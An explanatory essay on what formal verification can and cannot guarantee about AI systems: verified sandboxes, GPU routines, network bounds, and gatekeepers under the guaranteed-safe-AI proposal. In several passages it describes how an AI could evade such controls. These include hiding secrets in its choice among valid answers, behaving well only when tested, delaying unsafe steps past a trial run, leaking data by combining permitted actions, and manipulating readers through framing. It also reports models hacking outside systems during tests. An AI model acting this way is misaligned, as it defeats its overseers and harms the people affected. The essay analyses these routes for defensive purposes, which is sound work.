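Finding invariants now takes less effort for small programs, since Claude had to find them for the loops in 123 libraries. seL4's invariants are harder to find because they involve the whole kernel at once, and none of these projects attempted anything similar.

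Repairing proofs after a change should also become cheaper, because the theorem often stays the same and an agent can keep revising the proof in response to error messages. But when a change breaks the invariants, someone has to find new ones, as the seL4 team did during the person-year it spent adapting the proof to a new kind of capability.

People still have to decide what a program should do, read the specification, and check the model of the hardware against real machines. On seL4 these tasks took a small part of the total effort. AI can draft the specification and run the tests, but somebody has to read the draft. For a library like Signal's, people must trust 26,000 lines.

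## What could be proved about an AI system?

An AI system consists of a neural network and a lot of ordinary software. The network is a long calculation whose parameters, often billions of numbers, come from training. The ordinary software stores those parameters, runs the calculation on graphics processors and carries out the actions specified in the network's output. Proving things about this software is much like proving things about any other program, but proving them about the network is far harder. In some cases, though, we don't need a theorem about the network, because the network can output a proof that its answer is right.

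### The software around the model

An AI agent usually runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The obvious property to prove is that nothing in the sandbox can read or change anything outside it, except through channels that the operators allow. The seL4 team proved something close to this about its kernel. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Alcides Fonseca, 2026) reports that Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, has proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on the teaching kernel xv6. xv6 is far simpler than Linux, so this is still a long way from a proof about the systems that companies use.

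The code that decides who may copy a model's parameters needs a different theorem: no request succeeds unless a written rule allows it. Amazon's Cedar, a language for such rules, comes close. Its developers verified a reference version, now written in Lean, but Amazon runs a separate version in Rust. The developers said in 2024 that they only tested whether the two versions agree. They had considered running the Lean version itself but decided against it because few programmers know Lean and a bug in its compiler could introduce memory errors.

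Like seL4's theorems, proofs about a sandbox hold whatever the program inside it attempts, but they don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has, for example by sending a harmful email.

Users may also want evidence that a provider ran the model it advertised. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this for a single run, as the zkVMs described earlier do for ordinary programs. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one system, zkGPT, produces such a proof for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. zkGPT doesn't yet handle long answers. The proof shows only which calculation produced an answer, so it can be valid even when the answer is wrong.

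### Routines on graphics processors

Most of the work in running or training a model is arithmetic on graphics processors. Engineers call the routines that do it kernels, but they are unrelated to operating-system kernels. A bug in one of these routines may not cause a crash, so a long training run can continue with wrong numbers.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) describes a mathematical model of PTX, the low-level language that most tools for Nvidia's processors produce. The theorem for each verified routine states that if the inputs meet certain conditions, every run that finishes leaves the specified result in memory.

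Analyzing many threads is difficult because they share memory, and what one thread reads depends on what the others have already written. The model initially lets every read return any value, so that each thread can be analyzed by itself. It then discards every combination of runs that breaks Nvidia's memory rules.

One of the verified routines has two threads and a counter that starts at 0. Each thread adds 1 to the counter and receives the counter's previous value. The thread that receives 0 sets x to 1, and the thread that receives 1 sets y to 2. At first, the model allows both threads to receive 0, or even an unrelated value such as 17. But Nvidia's rules forbid another write between the read and the write of such an addition, so one thread must receive 0 and the other 1. Either thread may receive the 0, but every permitted run ends with x = 1, y = 2 and the counter at 2.

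The verified routines include matrix multiplication and a simple version of FlashAttention, a widely used method for one of the main calculations in language models. Together they contain 454 instructions. AI models helped write the 34,034 lines of proof, or about 75 lines per instruction. That is more than twice the typical figure for Anthropic's no-crash proofs, but these theorems guarantee much more. Half of the lines are for one matrix multiplication routine of 98 instructions, which fetches new data in the background while it calculates.

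The largest omission is rounding. The proofs treat the processor's numbers as exact, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, whereas the answer in the proof is 1. Engineers care a great deal about such errors because they can make training fail. Koska and colleagues cite an October 2026 project by Browne, Lee and Salvi that reasons about 32-bit floating-point numbers.

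The proofs also don't show that a routine finishes. They assume that the routine has no undefined behavior, and that both the chip and Nvidia's final translation step work correctly. The team wrote these simple routines by hand, whereas those used in practice usually come from compilers that optimize heavily. Other teams are working on more complicated routines. *SentryWard* (2026), for example, covers routines in which different groups of threads do different jobs.

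Even a complete proof would show only that the processor calculates what the model's parameters specify, which could be true of a dangerous model as well as a safe one.

### Bounding what a network can output

A theorem about the network itself usually states that for every input in some region, the output has a certain property. The most common property is local robustness. For an image classifier, this means that the label stays the same if no pixel of a particular image changes by more than a small amount.

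The main technique is bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output from limits on the input. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One neuron calculates x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂, and each replaces a negative result with 0, a very common operation called ReLU. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5.

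The simplest method tracks only the range of each number. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's result lies between 0 and 2, and the output is at most 4. This bound is true but too weak, because the method does not track that the two neurons share x₂, and any change in x₂ that raises one sum lowers the other.

A better method keeps each limit as a formula in the original inputs. It puts a straight line above ReLU, which isn't straight itself. For a number s between −2 and 2, ReLU gives at most s/2 + 1. Adding this limit for both neurons gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which simplifies to x₁ + 2 because x₂ cancels out. Since x₁ is at most 1, the output is at most 3.

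That still isn't enough, so we split the problem into cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not negative | Not negative | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Not negative | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Not negative | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The output therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the claim.

The weights in this example come from *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), which uses them to compare the first two methods without ReLU. Two neurons give four cases, and 300 could give 2^300. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. In practice, verifiers split only where the limits are too loose, and they process thousands of cases at once on graphics processors, whose memory then becomes another constraint.

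### The largest networks verified so far

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are its results on four sets of problems:

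| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and the problems that use it date from 2022. Its structure is much simpler than that of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The competition's dedicated transformer problems used two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters. To make verification easier, their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component.

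Companies don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of those transformers.

The properties are also far from alignment. The closest example is a sentence classifier that has to recognize when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers took a sentence, generated many rewordings, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. The theorem covers every list within the range of those examples. It doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside that range, and nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers.

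No formula defines a harmful answer, so we can't write down the property we would want to prove about a chatbot's answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to guarantee a limit on the probability of an unsafe output, whereas earlier methods only estimate that probability. This is more realistic than ruling out every failure, but it still requires a precise definition of "unsafe".

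The verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems and had no wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

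### Proofs based on how a network works

Robustness theorems apply only near particular inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had 8,320 parameters, calculated from the dimensions they give.

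The network has only about 17 million possible inputs, so one proof is to run it on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so the team looked for shorter proofs that use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parameters produce its behavior.

The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copy whichever gets the most. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the worst possible order and check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which leaves far fewer cases.

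The team measured a proof's length by the amount of calculation needed to check it. These are averages over 151 networks, whose true accuracy was 99.9%:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

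The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. This happens because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the network. The unexplained part looks like noise and has little effect in real runs, but a proof has to cover the case where all of it pushes toward a wrong answer. These worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next, so a proof about a model with many layers would presumably lose much more.

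Another obstacle was that people had to work out each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe for avoiding this. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity across many layers as a combination of a few recognizable features. The researchers tried the recipe on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got meaningful limits for individual layers, but the errors were too large to prove anything useful about the whole model.

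*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at narrower claims about a model's internals, which should hold across a set of similar inputs, not just one. It includes experiments on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and discusses what GPT-2 would require. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described compact proofs as limited to small models.

Compact proofs about larger models would be useful, but accuracy is a weak guarantee for safety. A model proved to be right 95% of the time could still do anything in the other 5%. To prove accuracy, we also need to know the right answer to every input. We know it when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but we can't for most questions people ask a chatbot.

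### Answers that come with a proof

If we can check an answer, we don't need to prove anything about the network that produced it, just as CompCert needs no proof about the code that assigns registers. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a similar approach, which became known as proof-carrying code, for running programs from strangers. The program arrives with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. A small checker examines the proof before the program runs, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the program's author, who could be careless, hostile or an AI.

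For some tasks, a model's answer can be checked without a separate proof. A short program can check that a timetable has no clashes, that a route on a map avoids forbidden areas, or that 83 × 97 is 8,051. But if the answer includes the claim that no shorter route exists, the model also has to supply a proof that covers every other route.

Code is the most useful thing to verify, especially when an older program can serve as the specification. According to Alcides Fonseca, the company Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle to speed up a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and prove that the faster version was equivalent to the original. Compilers, cryptography and chip designs also have precise specifications.

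A proof can't fully check the answers to most other requests. A model can't prove that its essay is good or its business strategy wise, although it might prove that the strategy's budget adds up. Plans for the physical world are somewhere in between. A proof can show that a robot's planned path avoids every obstacle on its map, but not that the map is accurate.

A hostile author also has some freedom within the specification. If thousands of timetables have no clashes, an AI could choose among them in a way that encodes a secret, like the program described earlier that answered 0 or 1 according to a secret bit. A specification that allows only one correct answer removes this freedom, but the author can still vary how long the program takes. For many tasks, though, we ask an AI because we don't know in advance which answer we want.

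### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing's argument rules out one kind of program checker, though people sometimes take it to show that program verification is impossible. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether that program will ever delete our files. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, stops without touching the files if the checker predicts it will delete them, and deletes them if the checker predicts it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

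We can still prove things about a particular program. It is trivial to prove, for example, that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never delete our files. seL4's developers proved that every system call finishes, although no method can decide whether every possible program finishes. They found the argument themselves, and Isabelle only had to check it, which always takes a finite time. A search for a proof may never end, but nobody has to accept a program until a proof is found.

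Some programs are hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

Neural networks are hard to verify because checking every input would take too much computation, not because the problem is undecidable. A network has a finite number of possible inputs and takes a fixed number of steps to produce each word, so in principle we could check them all. Undecidability becomes relevant when an AI agent writes programs that can run for any length of time.

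### A theorem about gatekeepers

Pérez-Acle's main theorem, from November 2026, is about an AI that submits a program to a gatekeeper, which has to decide from the code whether the program may run. For each decision, the gatekeeper must have evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. The theorem covers three rules separately: the program must never perform a certain forbidden action, must not let its output depend on a secret, and must eventually answer every request.

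The gatekeeper can detect every program that takes the forbidden action by running the program and waiting. But no gatekeeper can approve all the safe programs without also approving some unsafe ones. For the other two rules, it can't reliably detect all the violations either. For example, if a program's output stops for one value of the secret but continues for the other, the gatekeeper can't determine whether the first run will produce more output.

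The proof also gives a way to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will fail to approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would be unsafe, so a gatekeeper that never approves unsafe programs can't approve this one. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never performs the forbidden action.

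Whether a program will take a forbidden action within a time limit is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs. If it always answered sooner, a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and use the remaining time to do the opposite of the verdict.

The ingredients of the theorem are mostly old, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, and it is a smaller obstacle than its title suggests. It rules out a gatekeeper that approves every safe program and no unsafe ones. A gatekeeper can still approve only safe programs by requiring a proof of safety, though it will then reject some harmless programs too. Linux already accepts this limitation in its eBPF verifier, which lets small programs run inside the kernel only if it can establish that they are safe. An author whose program is rejected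 can often simplify it or add a limit to a loop. The program constructed in the theorem's proof never does anything visible, so nothing is lost by rejecting it.

The result about time limits also matters less when programs come with proofs, because it applies to a checker that has to judge every program correctly without them. A loop that counts to a trillion and does nothing else takes a trillion steps to run, but a proof that it never touches our files needs only a few lines.

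Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. Among those whose behavior could be established, running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. This is reassuring about programs that are unsafe by accident. But an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper could write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129, so a proof is much better than a trial run against such an AI.

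The theorem assumes that the forbidden action is a single, precisely defined operation. A gatekeeper can look for an instruction that deletes a file, but no instruction corresponds to deceiving a user or helping someone build a weapon.

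## Could alignment rest on verified parts inside an unverified system?

DARPA's attackers could run any code in Linux on the drone's mission computer but could not disturb the flight. Some AI safety researchers want to treat an AI model the way the drone's designers treated Linux. The model could act only through small, verified parts that would limit the harm it could do, whatever its goals, so nobody would have to prove that the model itself is aligned.

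This plan is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Tests alone give weak assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also detect a test and behave well only during it. A theorem about a separate gate avoids both problems because it covers every output the model could produce.

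### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known version of the plan is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It describes a system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

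A simple example shows how the three fit together. Suppose a tank can hold 100 units of water, and each minute an AI decides how much to let out, up to 10 units. In the world model, rain adds between 0 and 4 units a minute. The model assigns no probabilities to these amounts because nobody knows them. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

If the level is L and the AI proposes to release r, the level a minute later is at most L + 4 − r. The verifier therefore accepts the proposal only if L + 4 − r ≤ 100. When the level is 90, the verifier accepts any proposal. When the level is 99, the AI must release at least 3 units. Releasing 4 is always enough, so the verifier can do that itself whenever it rejects a proposal. "The level is at most 100" is then an invariant, whatever the AI proposes.

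It holds only until a storm adds 6 units in a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in 10,000 per minute, the guaranteed probability is about 87% over a day and practically zero over a year. A 99% guarantee over a year would require an ε of about one in 52 million. The real tank would do better, since one minute of heavy rain rarely causes an overflow, but long guarantees need extremely reliable models.

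Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker evidence than a proof, such as a risk estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing. Two of those colleagues, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had taken a stronger position in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They want proofs about physical machines too, such as DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Omohundro also wants proofs that "social mechanisms" resist manipulation. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that a powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness, so anything without a proof is probably unsafe.

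Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape. He objects that advocates of its approach talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible, but about today's AI models and the next ones when they argue that it is important. He concedes that these are often different advocates, but calls the whole program "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it.

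That complaint is fair, and the tank is the kind of closed domain it describes. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that advocates who really believed in the guarantee would have no reason to monitor their systems after deployment, as they plan to do. This objection is weaker, because the tank's guarantee depends on an assumption about the rain, the only one the proof had to make, and a rain gauge checks it.

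### Can anyone state the harm?

seL4's developers could state exactly which changes to data they wanted to forbid, and CompCert's developers could use each source program as its own specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot is much harder. Whether advice harms a reader depends on many facts about the reader's life, so guaranteeing that the chatbot never gives harmful advice would require an extremely detailed world model. We could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and medical recommendations than for robots.

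The 2024 paper ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties, such as staying inside a region. At level 7, the specification captures everything people might want in every context. seL4's integrity property would be at level 3. Full alignment, in which a system does what people intend even in situations nobody tested, needs a specification close to level 7.

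Level 4 is a compromise in which the rule is written in formal logic but a neural network determines what its words refer to. "No action may injure a person" then has a precise form, and a proof could show that the system obeys it whenever the network recognizes injuries correctly. Nobody can prove that the network does, so we still have to trust a neural network, though a different one.

Having AI write the specification doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying what AI agents plan to do, finds the same gap between correct syntax and intended meaning that Tolmach and Klaus described.

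One of Dalrymple's co-authors has replied to critics that it is enough to mark certain states of the world as forbidden for each use, without formalizing human preferences as a whole. This is plainly right for the tank. For other dangers, the dispute is about how much the description of a forbidden state can leave out.

DNA synthesis is the best example. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that to predict whether an unfamiliar virus would harm people, we would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a deliberately minimal cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A defender of the approach replied that Dickson was attacking a proposal nobody had made, and that the real one was to check narrower questions about what a synthesizer is making.

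Both are right, but about different theorems. A developer could usefully prove that a synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, along with near matches under some exact definition of "near". But a new pathogen designed by an AI wouldn't be on the list, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that case.

### Models of a machine and models of the world

The seL4 team needed a mathematical model of a processor, and even that model was wrong about interrupts on one of the team's boards. Guaranteed safe AI would often need a model of much more than a processor.

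Dickson compares the proposal with NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, since they use AI and their makers have spent heavily on safety, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by a supporter of formal verification, also concedes that a proof does not close the gap between the specification and the world.

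The published reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. The tank's model puts a limit on the rain instead of predicting it. A model of a street might similarly allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at any moment, but at no more than 3 meters per second. A car that is safe for every movement this model permits is also safe for the real pedestrian, and nobody has to predict what the pedestrian intends to do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modeling people this way, but Hatfield-Dodds considers it "risible" to expect such models to be both safe and useful for AI in general. Usefulness is harder to achieve than safety, because the car can never move if the model's permitted walking speed is too high.

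Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI that could endanger humanity would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably. The argument is clever but doesn't quite work. Such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can inspect. The AI also needs to predict the result of just one plan, while a verifier must bound the results of every plan it allows.

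They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. Writing those assumptions down at least lets other people check them for mistakes, as anyone can with seL4's.

### Parts designed for proof

The seL4 team designed its kernel to make a proof feasible. Nobody designs a language model this way, because its parameters come from training.

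Guaranteed safe AI avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require a theorem about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues let the model remain a black box, as long as a verifier can check its output. People can then write the gate, the permission rules and the sandbox from scratch with a proof in mind, as Omohundro also wants developers to do.

Designing code to be provable also matters less than it did. AI agents have now proved theorems about 123 existing libraries and about the code that encrypts Signal's messages, none of which was designed for proof. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recounts a request from a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI models, and whose plan for surviving advanced AI depended heavily on the security of SSH, a standard program for logging in to other computers. Proving theorems about SSH is now a realistic project.

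But all of these are programs, whose behavior follows exact rules. A power grid, a hospital or a reader's mind existed before the AI, and nobody can rebuild it to make a proof easier.

### Harm that goes around the gate

On the drone, every command to the flight computer had to pass through the component that checked its signature. Similarly, if an AI agent acts only by calling other programs, a gate can check each call before it goes through.

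Gates of this kind are already in use. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring an agent as it runs is the only approach among the 38 studies with demonstrated use in production. Monitoring's guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one experiment with agents that carried out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the outcome of the whole task safe.

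An agent might have permission to read a confidential contract and permission to send emails. If it reads the contract and then emails the terms to a competitor, neither action breaks a rule, but the combination causes harm. A gate that checks each action without a record of earlier ones will miss this.

Dalrymple's co-author suggests a design that combines short-term guarantees into a long-term one. An advanced AI controls the system while a simple backup controller stands by. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. The backup for the tank is to release 4 units a minute, and for a drone it might be to land. The verifier never has to check more than a step or two ahead, however long the system runs.

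A backup controller works when there is a safe state to return to. Once the contract has leaked to the competitor, there is no such state, because the controller cannot undo the disclosure.

### A component that looks for gaps

The comparison with seL4 holds in one respect even if the AI is hostile. seL4's theorem covers malicious programs, including any that are far more intelligent than the people who wrote the kernel.

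The theorem assumes that no program reads another's secrets by timing the cache. A faulty camera driver will practically never violate that assumption, but a capable agent could try to do so deliberately. Models have already broken into systems nobody asked them to attack. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures in July and August 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during tests.

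Anthropic's researchers write that AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most programs. Omohundro would call this the best argument for proofs, and for ordinary software it is a good one. If an AI can escape through any bug, removing whole classes of bugs is worth far more than it was against human attackers with limited time. But the same ability makes every flaw the proof does not cover more dangerous, so a proof may be necessary against such an AI without being enough.

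Gates that rely on interpreting language are especially weak. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no fixed set of AI guardrails is robust against every prompt from an adversary who adapts. The proof extends reasoning Kurt Gödel used to show that formal systems of mathematics are incomplete. A kernel's permission check doesn't have this problem because it compares a request with a list of capabilities, without interpreting what anyone means.

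A capable agent could also hide messages in its choice among acceptable answers, such as which of several clash-free timetables it returns. Dalrymple's co-author proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, the verifier could limit the number of acceptable answers. Neither remedy would help with an essay, because it has too many acceptable versions.

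### A permission check on a database

The comparison with seL4 works well for a company's AI customer service agent that looks up orders. The company wants the agent to access only the records of the customer it is talking to.

The check must remove other customers' rows before the database calculates anything. Dropping them from the results of each query isn't enough, because the agent could ask for the average of every order in the table, or ask to see one of its own customer's orders only if some other customer is in debt. Neither result contains a forbidden row, but both reveal something about other customers. The right specification is a form of non-interference, which requires the agent's results to stay the same if someone changes any other customer's records.

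That is a single sentence that translates directly into logic. Programmers can write a small check for the purpose. The proof has to cover every query the agent could send, but the same argument works for all of them, however clever, because the database calculates each answer only from rows that belong to the right customer.

The developers still have to close the other routes. The agent must not have the database password or be able to read the backups, which a kernel like seL4 can ensure. It must not be able to change which customer the session belongs to, so the proof needs an invariant that only the login service changes this. If the agent remembers one conversation during the next, it can tell the second customer about the first without sending a query, so the system has to clear the agent's memory between conversations.

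Even then, the agent could give its own customer false information, or learn from a slow response that the table is large. The proof would still prevent one serious and common kind of harm, whichever model the company connected.

### Advice that manipulates a reader

Suppose the customer asks an AI whether to have an operation. The AI could answer that 90 of every 100 patients survive it, or that 10 of every 100 die. Both answers state the same fact, but many people would react to them differently. An AI steering the customer towards refusing could give the second answer, and a verifier that checked every sentence for truth would find nothing wrong. Dickson makes a similar point about authentic photographs, which can mislead people when shown out of context.

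A specification would have to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Doctors also choose their words to influence patients, sometimes for good reasons. If we define manipulation by its effect, such as causing a decision the reader would reject after careful thought, the verifier has to predict both what the reader would decide after reading the text and what they would decide after careful thought.

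The method that worked for the pedestrian fails here. If the world model included every reaction a reader might have, just as the street model included every direction the pedestrian might take, the verifier would have to reject nearly every sentence, because some reader might react disastrously to almost any of them. To make the model useful, someone would have to rule out some reactions, but psychology provides no limit on reactions comparable to a maximum walking speed.

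The gate doesn't help much either, because the harm happens in the reader's mind after the text has passed through. The AI can also choose among an enormous number of true answers.

Dalrymple's co-author had described guaranteed safe AI as meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, since they might model and exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone could build a cautious but useful model of human psychology. The critic also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if such systems were used only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions.

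It would leave a fair amount of programming, chip design and mathematics, but hardly any advice, teaching, management or medicine. No theorem yet supports Omohundro's hope for social mechanisms that provably resist manipulation, and it isn't clear what such a theorem would state.

### From person-years to a forecast

seL4 and CompCert seem to offer a way to estimate how long alignment will take. The seL4 team needed 20.5 person-years to prove 8,700 lines of code correct. By Heiser's rule, effort grows with the square of size. An AI company's system might have a million lines of ordinary software, 115 times as many, which would take about 270,000 person-years. A thousand experts would need 270 years, and they would not yet have started on the network's parameters. On this reasoning, proofs will come far too late to matter.

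The calculation is wrong in several places. It is based on the effort people needed to write proofs by hand, but AI has since written 180 million lines of proofs. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that aims to cut the time for verifying critical infrastructure from person-years to person-days. The project hasn't achieved this yet, but proofs about ordinary code already take so much less work that any forecast based on 2009 figures is invalid.

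The proposal is to prove only the gate, whose size doesn't depend on the size of the model, whereas the estimate of 270,000 person-years also assumes that everything must be proved. By Heiser's rule, proving a permission check of 1,000 lines would take about a quarter of a person-year, even by hand. The rule is rough, and the gate also depends on a kernel and a processor, but the two estimates differ entirely because of how much is being proved.

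The calculation is also too optimistic because it uses only seL4 and CompCert, which are famous for having succeeded. It leaves out projects such as the UCLA kernel of the 1970s, whose developers never finished most of its proofs.

The most serious problem is that the cost calculation assumes we already have a theorem to prove. Writing the specifications took only a small part of the effort on seL4. For alignment, nobody has the specification, and we can't use a cost per line of proof to estimate how long finding one will take. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds begins by distinguishing difficult problems from "merely expensive" ones. Proving seL4 correct was mostly expensive, whereas defining manipulation is difficult, and we can't tell whether it will take five years or is possible at all.

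Events since 2024 bear this out. Replying to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety. The forecast about theorems has held up well, but the proofs that followed were about compression, encryption and crashes. Dickson had doubted that AI would improve formal models of the world before it was too late, and none of the large proof projects of 2026 modeled anything more complicated than a computer.

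An optimist can reasonably conclude that the work of proving code correct no longer has to delay protecting the software around a model. Sandboxes, permission checks and login systems could have proofs within months if companies wanted them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and predicts that it will protect substantial portions of the vulnerable components, though it will not remove every risk. But proofs about the surrounding software would not justify concluding that the model inside is aligned.

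One reason for pessimism is that proofs were never the only slow part. CompCert had its proof many years before it qualified for use in an airliner's computer, while AI companies replace their models several times a year. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable gatekeepers. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says that ARIA has moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools because AI has advanced faster than the agency expected. But pessimists know no better than anyone else how many years it would take to specify alignment.
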